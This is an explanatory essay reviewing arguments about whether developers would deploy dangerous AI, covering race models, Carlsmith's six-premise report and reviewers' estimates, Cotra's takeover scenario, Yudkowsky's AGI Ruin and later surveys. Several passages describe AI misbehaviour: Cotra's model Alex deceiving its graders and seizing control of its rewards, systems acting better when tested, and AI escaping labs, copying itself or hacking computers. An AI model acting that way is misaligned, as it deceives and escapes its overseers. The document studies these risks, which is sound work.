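The rows with the highest risk assume extreme hostility. A team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster has little reason to avoid risking one. Rival governments might conceivably feel that way, but the heads of two companies in the same city probably don't. Yet when five teams know each other's abilities, the formula still gives a 22% chance of disaster at an enmity of only 0.1. These teams want to survive, but each gives up a little safety for a better chance of winning.

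### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

The race model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues, all of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, ask why such races are not common in other industries. Being first to sell a new drug can be very valuable, but drug companies do not generally compete by skipping safety work. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies bear the consequences of their failures. Together these raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept.

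Carlsmith cites this argument as a reason to be careful with his own. He says that abstract models differ from "the concrete mess of social and political reality", and that we need evidence to know how much competition harms safety in a particular industry. Askell and colleagues add that being first may not be an advantage, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and enter a market when they know more about its customers and rules.

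But they expect these protections to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and its makers may not know either. Many of the people it harms may never have bought it. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. If AI improves very quickly, a court may rule too late to matter.

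The comparison with drugs also has a weakness that matters for misaligned AI in particular. Regulators can test a drug on volunteers before millions of people take it, but an AI system, unlike a drug, might behave better because it is being tested.

Legislators can do something about several of the other weaknesses. Amodei has said that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone will not ensure safety and regulation is also needed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, because he thinks liability by itself does not give companies the right incentives.

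Askell and colleagues also describe a more hopeful possibility, that fear of disaster can make companies more willing to be careful. They treat safety as a cooperation problem in which each company would prefer everyone to be careful but doesn't want to be the only one. Suppose that two careful companies would each get 10. If only one is careful, it loses 5 and its reckless rival gets 8. If both are reckless, they get nothing. A company then does better by being careful only if it is at least 71% sure that the other will be careful too. Now suppose both companies come to believe that if both were reckless, the resulting accidents would make each of them lose 4. Each then needs to be only 33% sure that the other will be careful.

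Askell and colleagues call this factor "shared downside". It preserves part of Shah's argument, because companies that fear the same disaster need less trust to cooperate. But they still need some trust, and they have to believe the disaster could happen.

### Developers who fool themselves

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, complained that its discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and not enough on people's biases. Carlsmith had called his framework a toy model, said that real decision-makers need not calculate anything, and included the quality of their reasoning among the things that shape their beliefs. But a reader could still imagine a committee that estimates the risk as honestly as it can and then decides.

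Nanda's complaint strengthens the deployment premise, because biased developers can release a dangerous system without deciding to accept the danger. In the earlier example, directors who fear death accept a risk of at most 0.1%. If they underestimate the risk by a factor of fifty, they will release systems with a true risk of up to 5%. A company that has spent billions on a model would like to hear that it is safe, and a long run of harmless releases makes the next one look harmless too. OpenAI gave good test scores more weight than the unease of a few expert testers when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

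Fear for oneself may not correct this kind of error. People who would be horrified to learn they were endangering their own children have a strong motive to believe they are not. Bias can also make people too cautious, as when a vivid story of disaster frightens them away from a useful technology. But the people most easily frightened by AI are less likely to run AI companies.

### Six weeks

A real case relevant to this debate occurred on 30 November 2026. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it had time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident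 had prompted the delay.

The six-week pause in pretraining that Amodei declared counts against the crudest version of the race argument, in which no company can risk slowing down by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

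The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reports the group's estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Lifland and Amodei can both be right, because Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued. The company may therefore give up a good part of its lead without much changing when dangerous systems arrive.

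Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Lifland expects that continuing this practice while AI takes over the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two would let developers greatly reduce the risk.

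These estimates come from a model of a process nobody has yet seen completed, so the exact number of days is not very reliable. The comparison still shows that a company whose chief executive publicly warns of disaster has chosen a delay it can tolerate, which is short compared with the time he says would help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why he continues to develop AI. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also says authoritarian states must not build it first. Carlsmith's framework includes both reasons, the first as a belief about the danger and the second as a wish to stop someone else from building AI first. By his own account, Amodei is not knowingly accepting a high chance of his own death, so his fear of death gives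 him no reason to stop.

He also argues that competition can improve safety. When new employees choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he admits it works best for a company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race on capabilities as well as safety, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are woefully inadequate. On that view, better practices at every company would not make up for reaching superintelligence sooner.

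In July, 1,386 employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI research. Amodei's September plan also relied on joint action for most of the slowing. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but limits on the speed of progress would require agreement among companies and then among governments. He noted that some agreements between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

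Lifland thinks this does not go far enough. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe. But if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

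## How did Carlsmith's 2021 report write the objections into the argument?

By 2021, people who expected developers to release unsafe AI had given their reasons in many places, including Bostrom's book, a Facebook thread and several interviews. Carlsmith combined such reasons into one argument with six premises, gave each premise a probability and multiplied the probabilities. Twelve reviewers then published comments on the report, and most gave their own probabilities, so we can check which premises they disagreed about.

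### Six premises

All six premises concern what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
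3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet in use than to build ones that would, but that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet such inputs and seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
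6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, makes and carries out plans, and understands the world well enough to predict what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith calls the dangerous systems in premise 3 practically PS-misaligned, meaning that flaws in their objectives will cause them to seek power in unintended ways on some input they actually receive.

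Carlsmith limits the argument to power-seeking because other faults are easier to contain. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it is meant to serve. That could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to gain more power or stop people from correcting it.

Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned if no physically possible input would make it seek power in unintended ways, and practically PS-aligned if no input it will actually receive would do so. A bookkeeping program that would move a company's money into its own accounts if it got the bank password is not fully aligned, but it is practically aligned if nobody ever gives it the password. The classic argument was mainly about what a superintelligence would want. Under Carlsmith's definition, the danger also depends on where people put a system and what they let it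 do.

### Where the decision to deploy comes in

None of the six premises is the deployment premise by itself. Carlsmith divided the subject among premises 2, 3 and 4.

The wording of Premise 2 changes over the course of the report. At the start, it covers incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems. In the final chapter, where Carlsmith assigns his probabilities, it covers only incentives to build them. The chapter that defends the premise is also mostly about why people would build agents when tools might be enough. His probability for the premise therefore reflects his confidence that people will have strong reasons to build APS systems, whether safe or unsafe, and not that they will want to release dangerous ones.

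Premise 3 is a claim about both engineering and what people will want to use. It is false if safe APS systems are about as easy to build as dangerous ones, or if safe systems are very hard to build but dangerous ones behave so badly that nobody wants to use them.

Premise 4 requires that somebody has released such systems and that they have done enormous damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Here Carlsmith had to decide whether power-seeking is "unintended" if the developers thought it likely and released the system anyway. Katja Grace had emphasised such cases in discussion with him. He counts the power-seeking in these cases as unintended, though not as unforeseen, and admits that this is not very principled. But if he had decided otherwise, his definition of misalignment would have left out the systems released by the most reckless developers.

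Premise 5 covers the possibility of switching a system off. Carlsmith calls this correction, meaning that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. Correction could be as easy as a laboratory noticing that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting it down, or very hard if the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He thought it might well succeed, noting that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, that fewer of them built nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have refrained from cloning humans.

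Critics can therefore dispute premises 3 and 4 if they think developers would never release a dangerous system, or premise 5 if they think developers would release it and then recall it. In the classic argument, a sudden jump in capability was the answer to both objections. Carlsmith distinguishes five versions of that jump, including very fast progress and an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and assumes none of them.

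Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound because the premises leave out some routes to disaster. A system might escape from a laboratory even if nobody wanted to deploy it, or people might build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

### What the footnotes show

Carlsmith writes that he wants to answer objections and reframings that appeared after the early work on AI risk. A footnote gives examples by Shah, Pinker, Drexler, Zador and LeCun, Garfinkel, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. This shows he had read them, but the later chapters are better evidence that they influenced his argument.

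Garfinkel's influence is the easiest to trace. Carlsmith begins the chapter on deployment with Garfinkel's objection, including the cleaning robot, and then narrows his own worry to systems that are at least superficially attractive to deploy. Premise 3 uses nearly the same words, so the objection has become a condition that the argument must meet.

Carlsmith credits Garfinkel in more than a dozen other footnotes. Some of the borrowed points, such as the reasons people might not build agents and the advantages of specialised systems, count against Carlsmith's conclusion.

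Drexler and Shah influenced Carlsmith's definitions. Under his definition, a planning system can consist of many parts that do not plan, and he says in a footnote that he wrote this and several neighbouring clauses partly in response to Drexler. He also avoids assuming that a capable agent maximises some quantity, an assumption Shah had criticised.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun had less effect. Pinker had joked that women evolved to be highly intelligent without a drive to conquer. Carlsmith answers that how much power people seek depends on how hard it is to get. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. To the argument that humans seek power only because they evolved to, he replies that instrumental convergence does not depend on an agent's history. But he takes one version of the argument seriously. Evolution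 did not select for creatures that leave power alone, and developers who tried to build such systems might find it fairly easy. He mentions this possibility again when explaining why he is not more confident in premise 3.

Hubinger and colleagues added a reason for worry rather than an objection to the case for catastrophe. They argued that training can reward the right behaviour and still produce the wrong goal. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze an AI trains on, the AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

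The report also influenced Garfinkel. He reviewed the finished version on Open Philanthropy's form *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and wrote that the section on why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views most. He added that he had already met many of the other points in drafts and conversations. The discussion of instrumental convergence convinced him least.

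### Ngo's version of the argument

Carlsmith wrote that the existing analysis most like his own was probably *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo was dissatisfied with the arguments already made, because the early ones fitted modern machine learning poorly and the later ones were scattered and brief, so he tried to make the most compelling case he could.

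Ngo called his case the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. As he summarises it, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals that will by default conflict with what people want. The argument ends with such AIs gaining control of humanity's future.

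In that argument, Ngo goes from developing the AIs to losing control of them without asking why anyone would release them. He does discuss deployment in the chapter on control, where he lists four factors that affect whether people could stay in charge: the speed of AI development, how transparent the systems are, whether people constrain them when deploying them, and how well people coordinate. There he considers how carefully people would deploy misaligned systems, but he does not make the decision to deploy them a separate premise.

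The comparison with Ngo makes it more likely that critics caused Carlsmith's change. Ngo had also rebuilt the argument for modern machine learning, but he did not add a condition about how attractive unsafe systems would be to deploy. Carlsmith added one after discussing Garfinkel's objection.

### Multiplying the premises

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final total if this premise were certain |
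|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder than attractive, dangerous ones | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Deployed systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He treated all these numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

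The incentive premise, that people will have strong reasons to build APS systems, makes little difference to the result. Certainty about it would raise the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%, while certainty about premise 3 or premise 5 would multiply the 5.1% by two and a half.

The objections about deployment lowered Carlsmith's total most at premise 3, to which he gave 40%. He expected it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would be safe in every possible situation. He was much less sure that it would be difficult to build one that was safe in the situations it would actually face, or that dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. To hide its goals, a system would need to care about the long term, gain enough from deployment and avoid detection, which he thought was a fairly specific combination. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults. He also expected lawsuits,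 regulation and fear of personal harm to make doubtful systems less tempting.

Carlsmith had similar doubts about premise 4. He expected warning shots first, and thought everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He still gave the premise 65%, because if premises 2 and 3 are true, developers are already building dangerous systems that at least some people are tempted to deploy.

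Carlsmith doesn't give the deployment premise a separate probability, but we can roughly estimate one from the probabilities he does give. If APS systems are feasible, the chance that premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 21%. His probability that someone deploys a dangerously misaligned system is probably higher, since premise 4 also requires the damage to reach a trillion dollars.

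An appendix reduces the argument to three premises and omits incentives. There he gives 35% to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive, dangerous ones, instead of the 40% he gives it when strong incentives exist. If the figures are consistent, they imply a probability *x* for the case without strong incentives:

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x*

This makes *x* equal to 15%. The figures are too rough to rely on heavily, but they suggest Carlsmith thought some dangerous systems could be tempting even if there were no strong general reason to build agents.

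### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked people with very different views to review the report. The reviewers included Garfinkel, Nanda, Lifland, Yudkowsky's co-author Soares, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, also reviewed it. A software engineer and an academic computer scientist reviewed it anonymously.

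| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment | 4. Damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
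| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
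| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares based his overall figure on the three-premise version and later added the six separate numbers as quick guesses. Apart from his 100%, the figures for incentives range from 20% (Thorstad) to 90% (Kokotajlo and Lifland). Four reviewers chose 80%, the same as Carlsmith.

Little of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo came from incentives. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six numbers gives about 44%, which is 107 times Garfinkel's total. His figure for incentives is only 1.1 times Garfinkel's, compared with 5 times for alignment, 3.2 times for loss of power, and 2.6 times for feasibility. Garfinkel had done more than anyone to raise the question of deployment, yet he agreed with Carlsmith that people would probably have strong reasons to build these systems.

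Thorstad gave incentives a low probability, but raising it to 100% would lift his total only to about 0.0001%, because he thought premises 3 and 5 were almost certainly false. His later work also concentrates on a different part of the argument. *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that people have used to support instrumental convergence. Nanda and the anonymous engineer both gave incentives 50%, so raising that to 100% would double their totals.

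The reviewers disagreed about deployment. Much of that question falls under premise 3, where their answers differed most. Wallace suspected that nobody could build APS systems without understanding a good deal about how to set their goals, and the engineer thought that greater capability might require better control. Both ideas resemble Garfinkel's argument about the cleaning robot. The engineer also gave premise 4 a probability of only 10%, trusting in warning shots and the reactions to them.

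Soares objected to premise 3 from the opposite direction, arguing in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a system need not look very attractive for someone to deploy it. He imagined a team whose AI draws up plans to kill everyone. The team retrains it until the plans no longer appear, although critics warn that this has only hidden the problem. In another story, a government has stolen a copy of an unsafe system and is using it recklessly, so the developers decide releasing theirs is the lesser risk. He expected the people in charge to bumble through the crisis, as in the novel *Catch-22*.

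Carlsmith found the story about the stolen copy easy to imagine. He doubted the other story, because he thought the head of a laboratory who read a literal plan to kill everyone would react much more strongly. He added that incompetence can also make people too cautious, as he thought it had with nuclear power. He also questioned whether deployment would be a single decision made with almost no idea of what would happen. He expected developers to give systems influence gradually, watch what went wrong and take back some of that influence. Soares's examples are invented and prove little about how often such things would happen, but they show that "superficially attractive" is a stricter condition than the deployment premise needs, because frightened people may release something they don't find attractive.

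### Does dividing the argument make it look weaker?

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland also objected to the method. Soares thought that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the final probability. Someone who gives every premise about 50% will get 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six, whatever the subject. He noted that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures. In a well-known example of the error, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of winning it.

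Multiplication is correct if each probability takes full account of the earlier premises, but that is hard to do. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is competent or incompetent at handling AI. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 20% chance of happening in the competent world and an 80% chance in the incompetent one. Considered separately, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the true chance that all three happen is

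½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.8³ = 26%.

If the first step happens, the world is probably the incompetent one, which raises the probability of the second step to 68%. If the second step happens too, the probability of the third is about 76%. A forecaster who assigns 50% to each step will therefore estimate the probability of all three at less than half its correct value.

Soares also complained that Carlsmith had made catastrophe, but not survival, depend on a series of conditions. To show the effect of doing the opposite, he suggested that to survive, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone could reasonably give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival.

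Lifland's version of the objection is more about deployment. He compared the problem to a board game in which players aim for positions that make winning very likely. Humanity would need to reach a state in which no actor anywhere will deploy an AI that takes power from people. He thought Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether one system, or a few, would cause a disaster, which makes it easy to forget how many developers have to hold back, and for how long. Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach such a state and that his report could have stressed this more. But he resisted the broader task of estimating the chance of a good future, because it would bring in war, misuse and many other topics outside his subject.

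Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some arguments do need many things to be true. A forecaster should multiply probabilities to estimate the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, and the result is tiny. Shortening an argument can hide such conditions. In his view, the case for catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it and lose everything. He also denied that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might survive with less than twenty years to prepare.

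Judging by the reviewers' own numbers, the method seems to matter less than Soares feared. His three-premise estimate was 77%, and his six quick guesses multiply to 69%. Adding premises lowered his estimate by 8 points, while his estimate and Carlsmith's differed by 72. But Soares was willing to write 95% and 100%, and the bias he described affects people who are not, so this comparison doesn't fully answer his concern. Kokotajlo gave an overall figure of 65% although the probabilities he gave the premises multiply to 44%, so he evidently thought multiplication left out much of the risk. Carlsmith's short version also gave about 5%, but he chose its numbers after getting used to the long one and admitted that it was only a weak check.

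Carlsmith conceded to Soares that he had been thinking of revising premise 5, because people may be losing control more generally in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. When he later raised his total to more than 10%, the note he added to the report gave no new figures for the separate premises. A new figure for either premise 5 or premise 3 could have doubled the total by itself, but a new figure for the incentive premise could not.

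## Did later versions of the argument keep the deployment step?

Carlsmith divided the decision to release a dangerous system among three of his six premises. Few later writers who restated the case for catastrophe kept those premises. Most either assumed that developers would release one or began at a point where the dangerous system already exists.

### Cotra's assumptions about developers

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, made the assumption openly in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra argued that misaligned AI will more likely than not take over if three conditions hold. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that companies make a "naive safety effort", working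 hard on everyday safety but taking only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. The third is that training on human feedback across many kinds of tasks keeps producing more capable models, until they can do scientific research by themselves.

She adopted the first two assumptions to work out what would happen if nobody took special care, not because she believed them. In her experience, discussions of how likely a takeover is tended to turn into discussions of whether people would build such systems and how they would respond to warning signs, so she set those questions aside. That is a reasonable way to study a danger, but quoting "more likely than not" without the assumptions presents a conditional claim as a forecast.

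Cotra's story follows an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. In the laboratory, Magma's staff look for bad behaviour and change the training to remove it, until no test they can devise finds any more. She expects this to work on faults that people can understand and test for, such as prejudiced remarks, encouraging self-harm or deleting a customer's code. But Alex also learns that looking safe earns high scores, and that deceiving the people who grade it sometimes earns higher ones. Magma then deploys many copies to do research. Once the staff can no longer follow what the copies are doing, Alex can do better by seizing control of its rewards than by pleasing people. If the staff catch an early attempt and penalise it, she expects Alex to become more patient.

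Cotra's story answers Garfinkel better than Carlsmith's example of clever chimpanzees did. Garfinkel thought a badly misaligned system would usually be too poor a product to sell. In Cotra's story, the work that makes the model fit to sell also removes the visible signs of trouble, so ordinary product development produces something both attractive and dangerous. The story assumes that Alex, the model, understands its own training very well and cares about something that control would help it get. Shah, for one, would question both assumptions.

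Cotra also leaned somewhat toward believing the racing assumption. She had the impression that many safety researchers hoped AI companies would push ahead until they reached a dangerous zone and then become careful. She was much less optimistic, because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep racing and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. This is the incentive premise, which her argument treats as background.

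She left it to Karnofsky, another colleague, to relax the assumptions. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) described what he called "the AI deployment problem". Cautious developers have to move slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves, but fast enough that someone less cautious doesn't cause one instead and nobody else's AI can overpower them. He hoped that cautious developers would together always be strong enough to prevent others from deploying misaligned systems or to stop those systems in time, though they might need powerful AI of their own to do it.

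Pinker and LeCun had asked why anyone would release a dangerous system. Karnofsky assumes that some developers are incautious and asks what a careful developer should do about them. His answer gives even the careful developer a reason to use a system it isn't sure is safe.

By 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, Karnofsky was also disputing the popular view that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that he strongly rejects it, and a part of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* is headed "The AGI race isn't a coordination failure". If he is right, some developers would hurry even without a rival, so mathematical models of reluctant racers explain less than they seem to. This makes the incentive premise easier to defend, but it also makes the danger harder to reduce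 by agreement, since a promise to slow down together appeals only to people who want to slow down. Karnofsky still gave roughly even odds that things will go well even if humanity remains reckless, so he does not think that careless deployment inevitably leads to catastrophe.

### Why it might not help to refrain

Yudkowsky addressed the objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He wrote that the world can't just "decide not to build AGI", because the chips used to train AI (GPUs) are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and getting published. He expected that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers hold back, he argued, they only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops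 completely worldwide.

This version of the deployment premise needs only one careless developer among a growing number, so it requires no theory of how a typical company behaves. LeCun's remark that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to omit safeguards is a weak objection to it, since one such developer would be enough. Yudkowsky's example of a powerful organisation whose leaders disdained talk of AGI safety was Facebook AI Research, which belonged to LeCun's employer.

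Yudkowsky also used the point against developers who hope to stay safe by building only weak systems, since a weak system would not stop another group from building a strong one six months later. He concluded that a careful project would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example, which he said he did not advocate, was destroying all the world's GPUs. In his account, any AI able to carry out a pivotal act is dangerous, so the careful developers end up running a dangerous system too.

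They then have to get it right on what he called the "first critical try". He listed several ways for a system to reach a lethal level. In the first, people authorise it to build molecular machines. In most of the others it acts without permission, such as by getting onto the internet and paying somebody to mix the ingredients for these machines, or by hacking enough computers to build something smarter than itself. As in the classic argument, people only have to run such a system for the danger to arise, and a separate decision to release it makes little difference.

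*AGI Ruin* gives no derivation for the figure of five developers in two years. A delay may also be worth more than Yudkowsky's phrasing suggests. He says that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle, and he contrasts the present situation with having a hundred years and unlimited retries. Decades of restraint would provide some of that time, though not the retries.

### An outline without a builder

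Almost three months after Yudkowsky's list, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlined the argument it set out to criticise. The first step is that if "superhuman AI systems are built", any such system will probably pursue goals. The next steps are that those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that a future with many such systems will then very likely be bad. The outline has no step in which anyone decides to build or release these systems. This omission is surprising, because Grace had pressed Carlsmith to consider developers who release a system even though they think it is likely to seek power. But she was summarising what she took to be the basic case, so the omission may reflect how people usually presented it.

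She returns to decisions about use in the details of her argument. One reason she gives for expecting bad goals is that a goal can be useful for a while but disastrous in the long run. An AI that cares only about maximising a company's revenue might make the company richer for some time before it had enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone's expense. Garfinkel's "unhappy valley" contained systems like this.

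Grace also mentions the market in her objection to the first step. An agent that always does whatever best advances a fixed goal has reason to want control of everything. But Grace points out that a system can reliably bring something about without being that single-minded. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would not look for surprising new ways to get a tidy house, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

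Grace argued that if single-minded agents tend to cause disasters when their goals are slightly off, they should also cause many small mishaps, which customers will notice. She expected the market to favour systems with enough agency to do most of what customers want, but not so much that the side effects outweigh the benefits. Garfinkel's argument about the cleaning robot is similar, but it concerns what a system's goal is rather than how hard the system pursues it. Grace added that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, because some side effects harm people other than the customers.

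Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered Grace's objections point by point. They thought existing work had already dealt with them, or that a slightly different version of the argument would avoid them. They proposed to call a system goal-directed if it can reliably achieve objectives, and argued that this ability becomes more dangerous as the objectives become more complex. Their definition makes it harder to rely on the market to keep out goal-directed systems, because customers with complicated jobs will pay for that ability.

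However, Jenner and Treutlein did not discuss how likely other people were to solve the problem without any effort by longtermists. Shah's optimism in 2019 had rested largely on expecting developers to do so. Jenner and Treutlein's exchange with Grace was much more about what AI systems would be like than about what their developers would do.

### A question of its own

In their 2024 survey, the philosophers Bales and colleagues again treated deployment as a separate question and gave three reasons why unsafe systems might be deployed. Some people may not take the danger seriously even as evidence mounts, as with climate change. Competition between companies and between governments may lead them to neglect safety. And a system may seem safe during development but become dangerous after deployment.

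The survey then considers an objection it traces to Pinker, that people control the design of AI and that catastrophe would be bad for business. It replies that well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the tools to prevent a disaster if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee. This answers the objection for hidden faults but doesn't explain why a company would ship a system with a fault it already knows about. The survey addresses that question only in brief remarks on complacency and competition.

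Bales and colleagues also suggest that people might voluntarily give AI systems a lot of power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Deployment itself would then transfer the power, and the AI would not have to escape confinement to get it.

Swoboda and colleagues address the question by sorting the "checkpoints" at which people could stop a dangerous AI. They consider the ones after superintelligence exists nearly hopeless. They see more promise in the decision whether to build it, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent anyone from doing so. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen, because new abilities have appeared in AI models unexpectedly and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

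The companies' refusal to pause in 2023 does not show that they would refuse when frightened, because the models of that year were not very dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies will behave worse later because more money will be at stake, but the lives of the people running them would be at stake too. Anthropic has also briefly slowed down on its own. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

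### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI instead of how a catastrophe might happen. The argument they analyse has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways. Scientific barriers might stop progress, or people might ban the research. If AI systems do become extremely powerful, they might have goals that leave people alone, or people might be able to detect and disable the systems with dangerous goals.

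The ban corresponds to Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer, and the last possibility to Schmidt's confidence that people would turn such a computer off. None of the four possibilities involves companies deciding, case by case, to keep their bad systems in the laboratory. That may be because Cappelen and colleagues consider what could happen over thousands of years, and restraint is hard to maintain for so long. A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing in any decade would have about a 36% chance of lasting two centuries and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

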